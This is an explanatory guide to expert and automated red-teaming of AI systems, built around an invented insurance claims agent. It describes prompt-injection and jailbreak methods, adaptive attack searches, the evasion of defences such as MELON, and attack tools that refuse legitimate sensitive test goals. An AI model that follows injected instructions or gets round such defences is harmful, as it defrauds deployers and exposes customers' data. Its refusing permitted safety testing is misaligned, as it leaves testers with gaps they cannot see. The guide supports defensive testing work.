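# Quarterly expert red-team assessments of AI systems: what they should cover beyond automated testing, and how to run them

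## What an expert red-team assessment of an AI system is

Red teaming means attacking a system, plan or organisation, with its owner's permission, to learn how a real adversary would succeed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for Prussia and red ones for the enemy. American simulations during the Cold War kept the colours, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as an authorised group that emulates an adversary and shows what a successful attack would do and which defences worked.

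After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the term "red-teaming" spread to AI and its meaning narrowed. CSET (2024), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that most people at that year's DEF CON, a large hacker conference, used "AI red-teaming" to mean typing prompts into a language model. An organisation that deploys AI needs to test the whole system, which is the model together with its instructions, tools, data sources and permissions, and the people who use or supervise it. An expert assessment is a time-limited attack on such a system that skilled people plan and lead, usually with the help of automated tools.

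Majumdar and colleagues would widen the practice further by having red teams question a project before anyone builds it. They think attacking a finished product misses much of red teaming's original purpose. Their criticism of how companies develop AI is fair, but someone still has to attack the system customers are using today.

### Benchmarks, penetration tests and bug bounties

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. It is good for comparing models because they can all be given the same items, but someone must think of a harm before writing test items for it. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) says that benchmarks measure harms people have already defined, while Microsoft's red team also looks for new harms and for harms specific to one product. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for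 AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports, for example, that when red teamers tested GPT-4o's speech features, the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. Nobody had intended this, and it seems unlikely that anyone would have written a test item for it in advance.

An expert assessment is much closer to a penetration test. In NIST's several definitions of *penetration testing*, assessors, typically working under set constraints, try to defeat a system's security features. One definition adds that most such tests look for combinations of weaknesses. All of this also applies to an expert assessment, but in practice the targets differ. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) drew on a review of 69 papers about conventional cyber red teams and 99 about AI red teams. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component. All of the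 AI papers did, but none reported scanning or exploiting the surrounding software.

Either habit leaves a gap, because attackers use whichever way in is easiest. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an operation in which the weak point of a video-processing AI application was an outdated media library. An attacker could use a crafted video file to make the service send requests to internal resources, without fooling the model. An expert assessment should therefore also cover the ordinary software around the model.

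SC Media, a security trade publication, separates the two kinds of test more sharply. It says that an attack on AI succeeds by manipulating the model's output and has no equivalent to taking over a machine. This is roughly right for a chatbot that only answers questions, but not for an agent, an AI system that takes actions through tools. An agent's output can be an action, as when a calendar assistant reads an email, finds a free hour and sends out the invitation. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) warns that an attacker who hijacks an agent may get it to run arbitrary code or send out data from the environment it is working in.

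A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders who report weaknesses. It brings in many people all year round, but they choose what to look at, and the rules determine what is worth their time. The safety bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March pays for text that hijacks a user's agent only if the hijack works at least 50% of the time, and it leaves jailbreaks to occasional private campaigns. This threshold keeps the number of reports manageable, but it also excludes many attacks that a patient attacker could use. If an attack works one time in ten and each try is independent, someone who sends twenty emails has a chance of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, that at least one succeeds. An expert assessment can look for such weaknesses because its owner chooses the scope and pays for the experts' time regardless of what they find.

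### Why AI systems need their own form of test

The one-in-ten attack illustrates the first difficulty, which is that a language model picks its words partly at random. Conventional software mostly gives the same output for the same input, so a tester who has broken it once can break it again. An attack on a language model may fail on Monday and work on Tuesday with nothing changed, so testers have to repeat their tests. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The organisers of the red-teaming event at DEF CON in 2024 likewise asked participants to show that an input was statistically likely to produce a bad output, and did not accept a single success as proof.

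Repeating attacks lets testers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which an attack reaches its goal. These two rates can differ widely. If testers try ten scenarios twenty times each, and six of the 200 attempts work, spread over three scenarios, the rate is 3% of attempts and 30% of scenarios. VentureBeat reported results from the February 2026 system card (the safety report a developer publishes with a model) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which resists attacks far less well than newer models. In a test where the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%. If each of the 200 attempts had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one would almost certainly succeed. The reported rate was lower, presumably because some scenarios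 gave way quickly and others hardly at all, which an average hides. In a constrained coding environment, the rate stayed at zero throughout.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat the measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, and argue that this probability has no definite meaning until someone states the threat model. In ordinary security work a threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they know and control, and what they want. For a school's homework chatbot it might name a pupil who can only type questions and who wants the answers to tomorrow's exercise. Chouldechova and colleagues write theirs as a triple (*s*, *D*, *C*):

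- *s* is the criterion that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker;
- *D* is the distribution of harmful requests from which the tests are a sample;
- *C* is the set of conditions, such as the attacker's resources and information.

In practice nobody can apply *s* directly, so a human or automated judge approximates it and sometimes makes mistakes. A success rate is therefore close to useless for comparing two systems, or the same system in March and in June, unless it is reported with the threat model, the judge and the number of tries.

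The second difficulty is that language models receive the developer's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one stream of text. NIST traces many of the security weaknesses in language model applications to this lack of separation, which two families of attack exploit.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to give help its rules forbid. For example, a pupil might get the answers from a homework chatbot by asking it to play a teacher reading aloud from the answer key. Prompt injection is text or an image that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types the instructions, as when a visitor tells a shop's chatbot to drop the shop's instructions and answer only in rhyme. It is indirect when the instructions arrive in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the user is then often the victim. In *Prompt injection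 is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve it for interview. Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, since an injected document can carry a jailbreak.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers eventually fixed SQL injection with queries that keep commands and data separate, so the database never treats data as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a fix, because a model has no internal category of "instruction" to protect and only predicts the next piece of text. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that someone without its privileges can manipulate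 into using them. Training and filters make this harder but do not rule it out, so he advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. This advice is also useful for testers, because a team that only tries to get an injection past the model, and never examines what the tools would then allow, leaves out perhaps half of the assessment.

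A system's behaviour also changes after the test. The usual causes, according to Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence*, are a new model version, different reference data, another tool or an edited system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives the model). A newer model is not necessarily safer in every respect. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside benchmark for prompt injection, but scored between two earlier models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on safety tests for coding and computer use. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, is more critical of the same document. It stresses that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and notes similar setbacks in OpenAI's documentation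 for GPT-5.5. Both accounts can be true, since results differ from one test to the next. A company that has just switched models cannot tell from either account how its own system will behave.

### Automated tests on every change, experts at intervals

Companies can't call in specialists every time an engineer edits a prompt, so they use automated red teaming between expert assessments. Software, often a language model, generates attacks, runs them and scores the results without a person directing each attempt. The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC07-BP05 Regular security assessments and red teaming* describes the usual division of work between automated tools and people. Automated scans run at every deployment and on a schedule. People carry out exercises at intervals that depend on each agent's risk, and use them to test novel scenarios suited to that agent's design.

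People are no longer better attackers than automated tools across the board. On one set of prompt-injection scenarios, the automated attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) succeeded in 84%, against 13% for human testers. The work is still split because experts first choose what to attack and what would count as harm, which CSET found automated frameworks could not do for their users. What the experts discover can then go into the automated suite as a regression test, which checks whether a weakness already fixed has come back.

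A round is one expert assessment in a recurring programme, from choosing the scope to retesting the repairs. As a starting point, Microsoft suggests testing high-risk agents every quarter and lower-risk agents every six months, with extra scans after significant changes. However, its guidance mostly describes scheduled automated scanning, so it doesn't establish how often people should attack the system themselves.

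### An insurer's claims agent

Suppose an insurer uses an AI agent to handle claims. The agent reads customers' emails and the photographs, invoices and forms they upload. It searches the insurer's claim files and keeps notes between sessions. It pays claims of up to $500 on its own and asks a clerk to approve larger ones.

Real insurers are close to this. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of the company's German pet insurance claims in 2025 were processed fully automatically. In Australia, several Allianz agents work together on claims for spoiled food, mostly small ones after storms. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* says processing takes under five minutes, up to a final human review. The invented agent has no such review below $500. Microsoft would test an agent like the invented one, which deals with customers and can move money,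 far more thoroughly than one that answers staff questions from a fixed set of documents.

Bullwinkel and colleagues advise starting from the damage and working back to the attack. An attacker might want any of these from the claims agent:

- payment for a loss that never happened, either below $500, where no person looks, or above it with the clerk's approval (forty false claims of $490 come to $19,600);
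- the addresses, bank details or medical papers in other customers' claim files;
- a wrong decision on somebody else's claim, such as a refusal or a payment to the wrong account;
- a jammed queue, so that honest customers wait;
- help that the insurer's rules forbid, such as advice on wording a false claim so that it passes.

What the attacker can touch is a separate matter, and it includes more than the inbox.

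| Part of the system | How an attacker could reach it |
|---|---|
| Emails | Anyone who knows the address can write |
| Uploads | A customer sends them, or an honest customer passes on a dishonest repair shop's invoice |
| Claim files | Uploads end up there, and a later search brings them back to the agent |
| Notes between sessions | The agent writes them from what it has read, including the attacker's text |
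| The clerk | Through the agent's request for approval, or by a direct call or email |
| Software around the model | A malformed file attacks the program that opens uploads |
| The model and its training data | Out of reach for most customers; an insider or a corrupt supplier might manage it |

A threat model combines items from both lists with what the attacker knows. For the claims agent, the attacker might be a policyholder who knows nothing about the model, can send emails and upload files, and wants a single payment of less than $500 for damage that never happened. The attack succeeds when the money leaves the insurer's account.

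## What automated red teaming finds and what it leaves open

Once someone has written a threat model like the one for the dishonest policyholder, software can do much of the attacking. It can send hundreds of emails and invoices to a test copy of the claims agent, check each time whether any money moved, and try again. Its success depends mostly on how it picks the next attempt. The weakest tools work through a fixed list.

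### Fixed lists of attacks

Some automated tools use a fixed list of attack prompts that have worked on some model in the past. They send each prompt to the target model and check the reply. Garak, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, largely works this way. Its *probes* send prompts meant to elicit one kind of bad behaviour, and its *detectors* look for that behaviour in the reply (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026, *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*).

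Lists take little effort to run and are repeatable, so they make good regression tests. Passing them is poor evidence that a system is safe, because developers know the public lists too and often train their models on them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) measured how much this matters using AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does office tasks while an attacker's text sits in the material it reads. The benchmark's standard attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, but attacks that software revised as it went along worked in 75% of test cases. The developers of MetaSecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama model trained to resist injected instructions, had reported that standard attacks succeeded in 2% of cases, but the revised attacks succeeded in 96%.

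A company that runs only a public list of test prompts against a recent model should expect a clean result whether or not its system is safe.

### Search that revises its own attacks

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises in response to the defence it meets. Nasr and colleagues describe the automated versions as a loop of four steps, which for the claims agent might run as follows:

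1. Propose: a language model writes several versions of a repair invoice, each containing an instruction to the agent.
2. Score: the tool uploads each version to the test copy and grades how close the agent came to paying.
3. Select: the tool keeps the most promising versions.
4. Update: the tool returns these to the language model, with their grades and a record of what the agent did, and asks for better ones.

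The grade has to be finer than success or failure, because if nearly every early attempt fails, the search has nothing to improve on. Nasr and colleagues therefore had a second language model grade each attempt from 1 to 10, so an invoice that got the agent to open the payment form would rank above one the agent ignored. Their search generated eight candidates at a time and could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. It also kept a stock of good candidates that differed in length and content, so that copies of one idea didn't crowd out the rest.

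The search rarely needed its full budget. When it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. An attacker who only has to send emails could make that many attempts.

Some automated tools use gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's output. These tools are slow and need access to the model's internals. The best-known method takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to tune a string of about 20 word pieces. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient-based attacks unreliable against language models and generally recommend methods that work on ordinary text.

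The researchers attacked 12 published defences, choosing the methods they thought most likely to work against each one. They got past most of the defences in more than 90% of cases, although the developers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. They got past PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, somewhat less often, in 71% of cases.

Their attack on a defence called MELON succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. MELON runs the agent twice, once with the user's real request and once with a harmless request to summarise the same material. If the agent takes the same action both times, the material must have prompted it, so MELON raises an alarm. A search without this information succeeded in 76% of cases. When the researchers gave the attacking model a full description of MELON, it soon wrote texts that instructed a summarising model to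 ignore the malicious part, and the success rate rose to 95%. A company that hides its defences from its own testers will therefore underestimate how often attacks can succeed.

The researchers deliberately left out one family of defences, in which agents fix their plan before they read any outside text, so an injected instruction can't add a step. Against these agents, the attack would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, however long the search ran. But this design suits only some tasks, because an agent that must read a claim before deciding what to do next can't fix its whole plan in advance.

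### Agents that choose and combine attacks

Dozens of published attacks now follow some version of this loop. Tree of Attacks with Pruning tries several rewrites of a prompt at once and drops the weak ones. Crescendo opens a conversation with harmless questions and moves step by step towards the forbidden one. Toolkits such as Microsoft's PyRIT include many of these attacks, but the tester has to know which ones suit the target and write code to combine them.

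*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), from the security firm Dreadnode, describes an agent that does this work. The agent can draw on more than 45 attacks, 450 transforms and 130 scorers. A transform is a way of rewriting a prompt, such as translating it or putting it into code. The operator describes the goal in plain language, and the agent picks the attacks and transforms, runs them, scores the replies and sorts the findings by severity.

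Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes a test of Llama Scout, a model that Meta released in April 2025, with 68 goals that covered harmful content and bias. One operator got from written goals to 674 completed attacks in about three hours, and about 85% of the attacks succeeded. Crescendo and prompts that gave the model a false persona worked every time. Prompts in Base64, a common text encoding, worked 75% of the time.

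This is impressive throughput, but it is weaker evidence of attacking strength because the target was a mid-size open model that was already a year old. The goals also concerned only what the model would write, so the case provides no evidence about tools, payments or clerks. A full assessment with all the attack types and harm categories would take days, by the paper's estimate.

*AutoRedClaw* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) automates an earlier stage of the work, creating the tests. It targets personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files between sessions. For each test, the software writes a task for the user and a task for the attacker, then builds the files and web pages the assistant will need and writes the condition that decides whether the attack worked. More than 30% of the attacks it generated were effective, at less than ten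 cents per success. Li, Hu and colleagues used the results to build a benchmark of 330 cases, and attacks succeeded in over half of the cases on most of the assistants tested.

### Self-play and GPT-Red

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* reports that older automated attackers tended either to repeat well-known strategies or to produce new ones that didn't work. Self-play is meant to correct this by training an attacker and a defender against each other. Once the defender has learned to resist a strategy, the attacker gets no reward for repeating it.

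OpenAI built GPT-Red in this way, starting from GPT-5.5. GPT-Red has a terminal, in which it can write files and run programs, and a tool that sends a draft attack to the defender and returns what happened. It can change one sentence of a draft and send it again, or write a program that tests many variants at once. One round of training goes like this:

1. The training software draws an environment, which consists of a conversation, some files and one of several defender models.
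2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the output of a tool, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to post a secret key to a web address. It also supplies some background, such as the user's last message.
3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the defender until it is ready to submit one. The software throws away the defender's responses to the drafts.
4. Programs and language models check that the attack keeps to the rules. An invalid attack earns nothing.
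5. The software inserts the final attack at the chosen place, and the defender carries on from there.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack reaches its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.

The defender's reward has two parts for a good reason. A model that refused every request would be very hard to hijack, and useless.

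In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow class of attack. OpenAI therefore trained it against many defenders with different strengths. When an early version was trained against nine defenders, the attacks it found for one did not always work on the others, so it had learned to look for particular weaknesses. Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later, it used more elaborate attacks, including text that imitates the defender's own chain of thought.

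GPT-Red works under a fairly strict threat model. It may change a single tool output or a small set of unprivileged files, but not protected files, such as the one in which a user keeps standing instructions for the agent. It can query the defender only a limited number of times. However, it sometimes has access to the defender's full record of work and the probabilities of the words the defender chose, which an outside attacker would rarely have.

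OpenAI used about as much computing power on GPT-Red, its automated red-teaming system, as on the reinforcement learning for its recent production models. GPT-Red found working attacks against every model in the GPT-5 series before GPT-5.6, and it also successfully attacked an AI agent running a real vending-machine business. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In scenarios from a public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attacks on GPT-5.6 worked.

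OpenAI keeps GPT-Red for internal use, so a company that deploys AI will be testing with weaker tools. If the company uses a model like GPT-5.6, the developer has already trained that model against a stronger attacker than any the company can run. The company can therefore expect a good score from a public tool, and the remaining weaknesses are more likely to lie in how it has connected the model to its own data, tools and staff.

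### Why comparisons with people disagree

Nasr and colleagues found that human attackers collectively outperformed an automated search. They held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, and also ran their search on 29 of the competition's scenarios. In each of these, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Only three participants tried all 29. The best of the three succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two succeeded in fewer than the search did.

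The entrants' combined 100% success rate is due in large part to how many of them there were. If each of 200 entrants independently had a 2% chance of solving a scenario, the chance that at least one would solve it is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. The automated search ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have helped it considerably. A team of four experts is more like the best individual entrant than the whole crowd, so a company that hires such a team shouldn't expect it to find everything.

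In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people at 30 puzzles on Crucible, a site run by Dreadnode. The puzzles involve tasks such as getting a protected language model to give up a secret. Counting each person's work on each puzzle as one case, people who used automation solved 69.5% of cases, compared with 47.6% for people who worked by hand.

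The visitors chose their own method, however. Someone who writes a script for a puzzle is probably more skilled, or at least more determined, than someone who types a few messages and leaves. The average automated session contained 472.5 attempts and the average manual session eight. The classification also depended partly on volume, since any session with more than 1,000 requests counted as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. So the gap in success rates reflects persistence as well as automation. More than half of the "automated" cases also included manual work, and these mixed cases had a success rate of 63.1%, against 76.9% for the purely automated ones.

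Two of the puzzles show what automated and manual attacks are each good at. In one, a script took 614 tries, more than most people would have made, to get the contents of a hidden table out of a database. The request that worked misspelled the table's name. In the other, a person got the secret on the twelfth try by presenting the request as a riddle. When manual attacks succeeded, they were also faster, with a median of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6 for automated ones, but this is partly because people tend to solve easy puzzles by hand.

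The largest gap by far is the one already mentioned. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, while people succeeded in 13%. The scenarios come from a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models without leaving any sign of it in the agent's final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition.

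Dziemian and colleagues report success rates by attempt and by scenario, and the 13% matches neither. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Together, the entrants broke Opus 4.5, the most robust model, in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%).

For GPT-5.1 the pooled share must be at least as high, at 35% or more. The benchmark that Dziemian and colleagues built from the competition contains 109 successful attacks on this model, with at most nine from any scenario. The attacks must have come from at least 13 scenarios, because 12 could have supplied only 108. The model faced at most 37 scenarios, and 13 out of 37 is 35%.

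The 13% is more likely an average over single attacks. OpenAI's paper calls it an average attack success rate, and reports that GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote one attack without first trying it on the target, and much better when it could query the target. If this reading is right, the headline comparison is between one human attempt and an attacker that had already tested its drafts. GPT-Red is still the stronger automated attacker, since it beat GPT-5.5 with the same number of queries. It may well beat the pooled attempts of a crowd too, but the 13% doesn't show whether it would.

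| Comparison | People | Automated attacker | Who counts as "people" | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasr and colleagues, 29 scenarios | 100% | 69% | All entrants together | Usually up to 500 people, against one search of up to 800 queries |
| The same 29 scenarios | 75% | 69% | Best single entrant | Effort varied between scenarios |
| Mulla and colleagues, 30 puzzles | 47.6% | 69.5% | Each person on each puzzle | 8 per manual session, 472.5 per automated session |
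| OpenAI, attacks on GPT-5.1 | 13% | 84% | Probably an average over single attacks | GPT-Red could test drafts on the target |

The automated attackers also differ greatly in strength. The search in the first two rows used a general-purpose model from 2025 that was not trained to attack, whereas GPT-Red was trained specifically for it.

Averages over entrants also hide how well the best people do. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. One person wrote all 63 attacks in a family that worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An expert team should include people like that, and none of these comparisons measures what such a team can do in two weeks.

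It is fairly clear that a company should use automated attackers first when someone can state the goal exactly and a program can check the result. They are cheap and well suited to repetitive work. Writing the next hundred versions of an invoice, for example, would waste an expert's time.

### Scorers that attackers exploit

An automated attacker optimises for a score, which is only a proxy for harm. One of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, StruQ, is meant to stop an attacker from making a model print a chosen phrase. In one version of the test, the attacker could choose both the phrase and the text around it. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This raised its score without showing whether the defence worked.

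OpenAI's attackers found similar gaps. In one exercise, the defender was instructed never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms, and a program checked its answers. When the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, the program counted the Chinese characters as forbidden symbols and recorded a successful attack, although an ordinary reader would see nothing wrong with the answer. OpenAI also replayed human-written attacks from the competition against GPT-5.6, and the only apparent success was another grading mistake.

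When automated testing wrongly counts an attack as successful, a person can at least check the result. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. Help Net Security expects this kind of triage to become the valuable skill, and warns that a dashboard with 232 critical findings is easy to mistake for security.

Harms that the scorer can't detect are more dangerous, because they don't appear in the results. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that most automated attackers learn from content-safety classifiers, which are models that recognise content such as abuse or criminal advice. These classifiers' training data contains few examples of stolen data or malicious code. An attacker that learns from such a classifier wouldn't be rewarded for causing a data leak, so its training doesn't push it to look for one.

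Their own method starts from a goal stated in words. A large model turns the goal into specific examples, ways to disguise the request and a scoring guide, and a small model then learns to attack by trial and error. The small model also improved on goals it had not been trained on. They checked those results with Garak's detectors, which were not used in training. The method makes scorers much easier to write, but somebody still has to think of the goal.

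The claims agent would need several scorers, and some would be much more reliable than others. A program can check whether $490 left the account, or whether another customer's address appears in an outgoing email, if it appears in full. It is harder to check whether the agent wrongly refused an honest claim, because someone has to read the claim and know the policy. It is harder still to check whether a clerk approved a payment because of a misleading summary, and the tester would probably have to ask the clerk.

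### Attack agents that refuse

The models inside attack tools have their own safety training. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that the Dreadnode agent sometimes declined to set up legitimate tests on sensitive subjects, such as self-harm and chemical or biological weapons, because the underlying model took the operator's goal to be harmful. For the Llama Scout case, the team therefore used Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model, as the attacker, and also used it to judge the results. This avoided the refusals, but a model that misunderstands a harm when attacking could make the same mistake when judging.

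Large developers can get around this. OpenAI used an internal model without the usual refusals in several of its experiments, and Nasr and colleagues trained their attacker from a model with no safety training. Most companies don't have either kind of model. Padmakumar and colleagues turned an ordinary safety-trained model, the small Qwen3-8B, into an effective attacker, but that requires a training run and people who know how to do one.

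A refusal by the tool's own model is easy to overlook in a report. If the insurer asks its tool to get the claims agent's advice on wording a false claim, and the tool's model declines to help with fraud, the report will show zero successful attacks, just as it would if the agent had resisted a thousand attempts. Reports should list goals that the tool refused separately from goals that it tried and failed to reach, and the experts should test the refused ones.

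### What people settle before the attack begins

OpenAI adds a footnote to its comparison with people. GPT-Red's result does not make it better than human red-teamers in every respect, because people may find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red did not consider. This caveat follows directly from how the training works. Before GPT-Red made its first attempt, other people or programs had already fixed four things:

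- the goal, such as stealing data or deleting a directory;
- the place where the attack goes in, such as one email or one search result;
- the limits on the attacker, such as which files are off limits and how long the text may be;
- the test that decides whether the attack worked.

Fixing these is sensible because training needs a clear reward, and because an attacker that could edit anything would learn nothing useful. But a real attacker isn't bound by any of them, so expert time is best spent checking whether the insurer has fixed them correctly.

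An automated tool tests for the goal its operators set. That goal might be to get a payment above $500 without a clerk's approval. The tool could fail a thousand times and not flag forty separate claims of $490 that went through, because the goal didn't cover them. An expert who asks the fraud department how people cheat the company would probably hear about small repeated claims on the first day.

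The same doubt applies to the insertion point. GPT-Red changes one tool output or a few files. Someone attacking the insurer could upload an invoice, wait for the agent to write a note about it, and then call the clerk to say the payment is overdue. Each step might be harmless on its own, and a tool that only edits invoices would never test them together.

The limits set for automated testing are often based on someone's belief about the system. If the insurer's engineers specify that an attacker can't write to the agent's notes, the automated tool won't try attacks that do. An expert should check that assumption, and would find it false because customers' text ends up in the notes.

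The success test matters most where no program can apply it. For the claims agent, this means reviewing by hand at least a sample of the cases in which a claim was wrongly refused or a clerk was misled. If an expert finds a clear sign of harm that a program could check, such as a change of bank details shortly before a payment, that check can become a new scorer, and the automated tools can then test for it.

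AutoRedClaw is a partial exception to this division of labour. Its software sets the tasks, picks the insertion point and writes the success test, but it works within a grid that Li and colleagues drew up. The grid pairs nine kinds of risk with twelve attack strategies, and combines these 108 pairs with two stages of attack and five kinds of file, for a total of 1,080 combinations. It does not cover attacks through people, such as a clerk who answers the phone. Even within the grid, the generator kept returning to a few familiar pairs when left alone, so the researchers had to steer it with summaries of what it had already covered.

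The grids will get wider, as OpenAI has already found that more capable models are better at thinking up goals for an attacker. Experts can use this help too. A language model could suggest, in a minute, fifty ways to cheat an insurer. But its suggestions would miss details of the particular company, such as which requests the clerks approve without checking on a Friday afternoon. The experts can learn these details by watching the clerks and asking them questions.

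Dheekonda, who has good reason to promote his own tool, also sees limits to it. He told Help Net Security that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, deception that depends on context, new combinations of exploits, and systems with little history of attacks. Nobody had formally compared the agent with expert operators, so this is an informed opinion and may not stay true. It gets some support from OpenAI's GPT-Red, which has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns, attacks that use images or other media, and jailbreaks. OpenAI plans to extend GPT-Red to all three. An insurer should give these areas more expert time in its next round, and check before each later round whether its automated tools have caught up.

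## Finding new kinds of attack

An insurer's automated tools will get steadily better at attacks that somebody has already described to them. Experts are more useful for attacks that nobody has described yet. But "new" is a loose word, and the discoveries it covers differ a lot in value:

- new wording for a known attack, as when an invoice that orders the claims agent to pay makes the same demand more politely, or in Portuguese;
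- a new channel for a known attack, as when the order appears in a photograph of a damaged ceiling, or in the name of the uploaded file;
- a new class of attack, which works because the designers relied on an assumption that nobody had tested.

Bullwinkel and colleagues report that Microsoft's red team found a new way to attack a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for illegal content, but often complied when the team laid the instructions over a picture. The paper also cites a class of attack, new at the time, that other researchers had found in GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot. Encryption hid the words of a reply but not the length of each word piece, and an attacker could use those lengths to reconstruct the text. Safety training couldn't have prevented this, because the attack didn't exploit any weakness in the model.

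A class of attack is new if nobody responsible for the system under test knows about it, though the boundaries between classes are blurry. For example, a fraud investigator may have seen a trick many times, but if no AI tester has tried it on an AI claims agent, it is still a new class for the insurer.

Experts should spend little time on new wordings of known attacks, which automated search produces much faster. A new channel needs a person at the start, because someone has to notice, for example, that the agent reads file names. Software can then send the usual attacks through it. A new class of attack needs more expert time, because someone has to question an assumption the designers made and work out how to test it.

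A new attack can be as simple as writing on a picture, so evidence that real attackers use simple techniques doesn't show that they rarely try anything new. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of 100 web pages that seemed to have evaded a phishing detector, mostly through simple tricks such as cropping a picture or stretching a logo. They sensibly recommend that red teams try simple techniques first.

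### What freshly written attacks reveal

The best-known measurement of what new attacks add comes from the US AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes using the AgentDojo benchmark to test an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

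Red teamers from the institute and its British counterpart wrote new attacks using a random sample of the tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office, then tried the attacks on office tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and the messaging service Slack, so an attacker would not have needed to know much about the particular system.

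The jump is another reason to distrust a good score against a fixed list of attacks. It is weaker evidence that people have to write the new attacks, because NIST's post doesn't describe the winning attack, which may have differed from earlier ones only in wording. Automated search has also since produced jumps of the same size against other targets.

The team also added tests for some harms that worried the institute but were missing from AgentDojo, a change that a search would not have made. They tried to make the agent run a program from an untrusted address, send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and write personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently did what the attacker wanted in all three tests.

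Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes a plan to develop shared frameworks, datasets and workflows with NIST for tests that look for unexpected behaviour and routes to misuse. These shared resources should make assessments easier to repeat and compare. They will help less with finding new kinds of attack, because many of the assumptions worth testing are specific to one company's system.

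### Testing what the design takes on trust

Waiting for inspiration is a poor way to find a new class. A team can look for untested assumptions more or less systematically:

1. Draw how data and authority move through the system. For data, show who supplies it, where it ends up and who reads it next. For authority, show who or what can approve, pay, delete or disclose something, and on whose word.
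2. Write down each assumption about trust. Look for places where material from someone with little authority reaches a person or program with more.
3. Rank the assumptions by the harm that would follow if they were false.
4. Design the cheapest test that could show an assumption to be false.
5. Widen any success into a class, by changing one thing at a time until it is clear what made the attack work.

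Few of these assumptions appear in the design documents. A tester can find them by asking the engineers why a customer couldn't do some harmful thing. The reason they give is usually an assumption, and the tester should add it to the list as a statement that could turn out to be false. For example, the tester could list "nothing a customer writes can change the agent's notes" rather than "the notes are safe," which is too vague to test.

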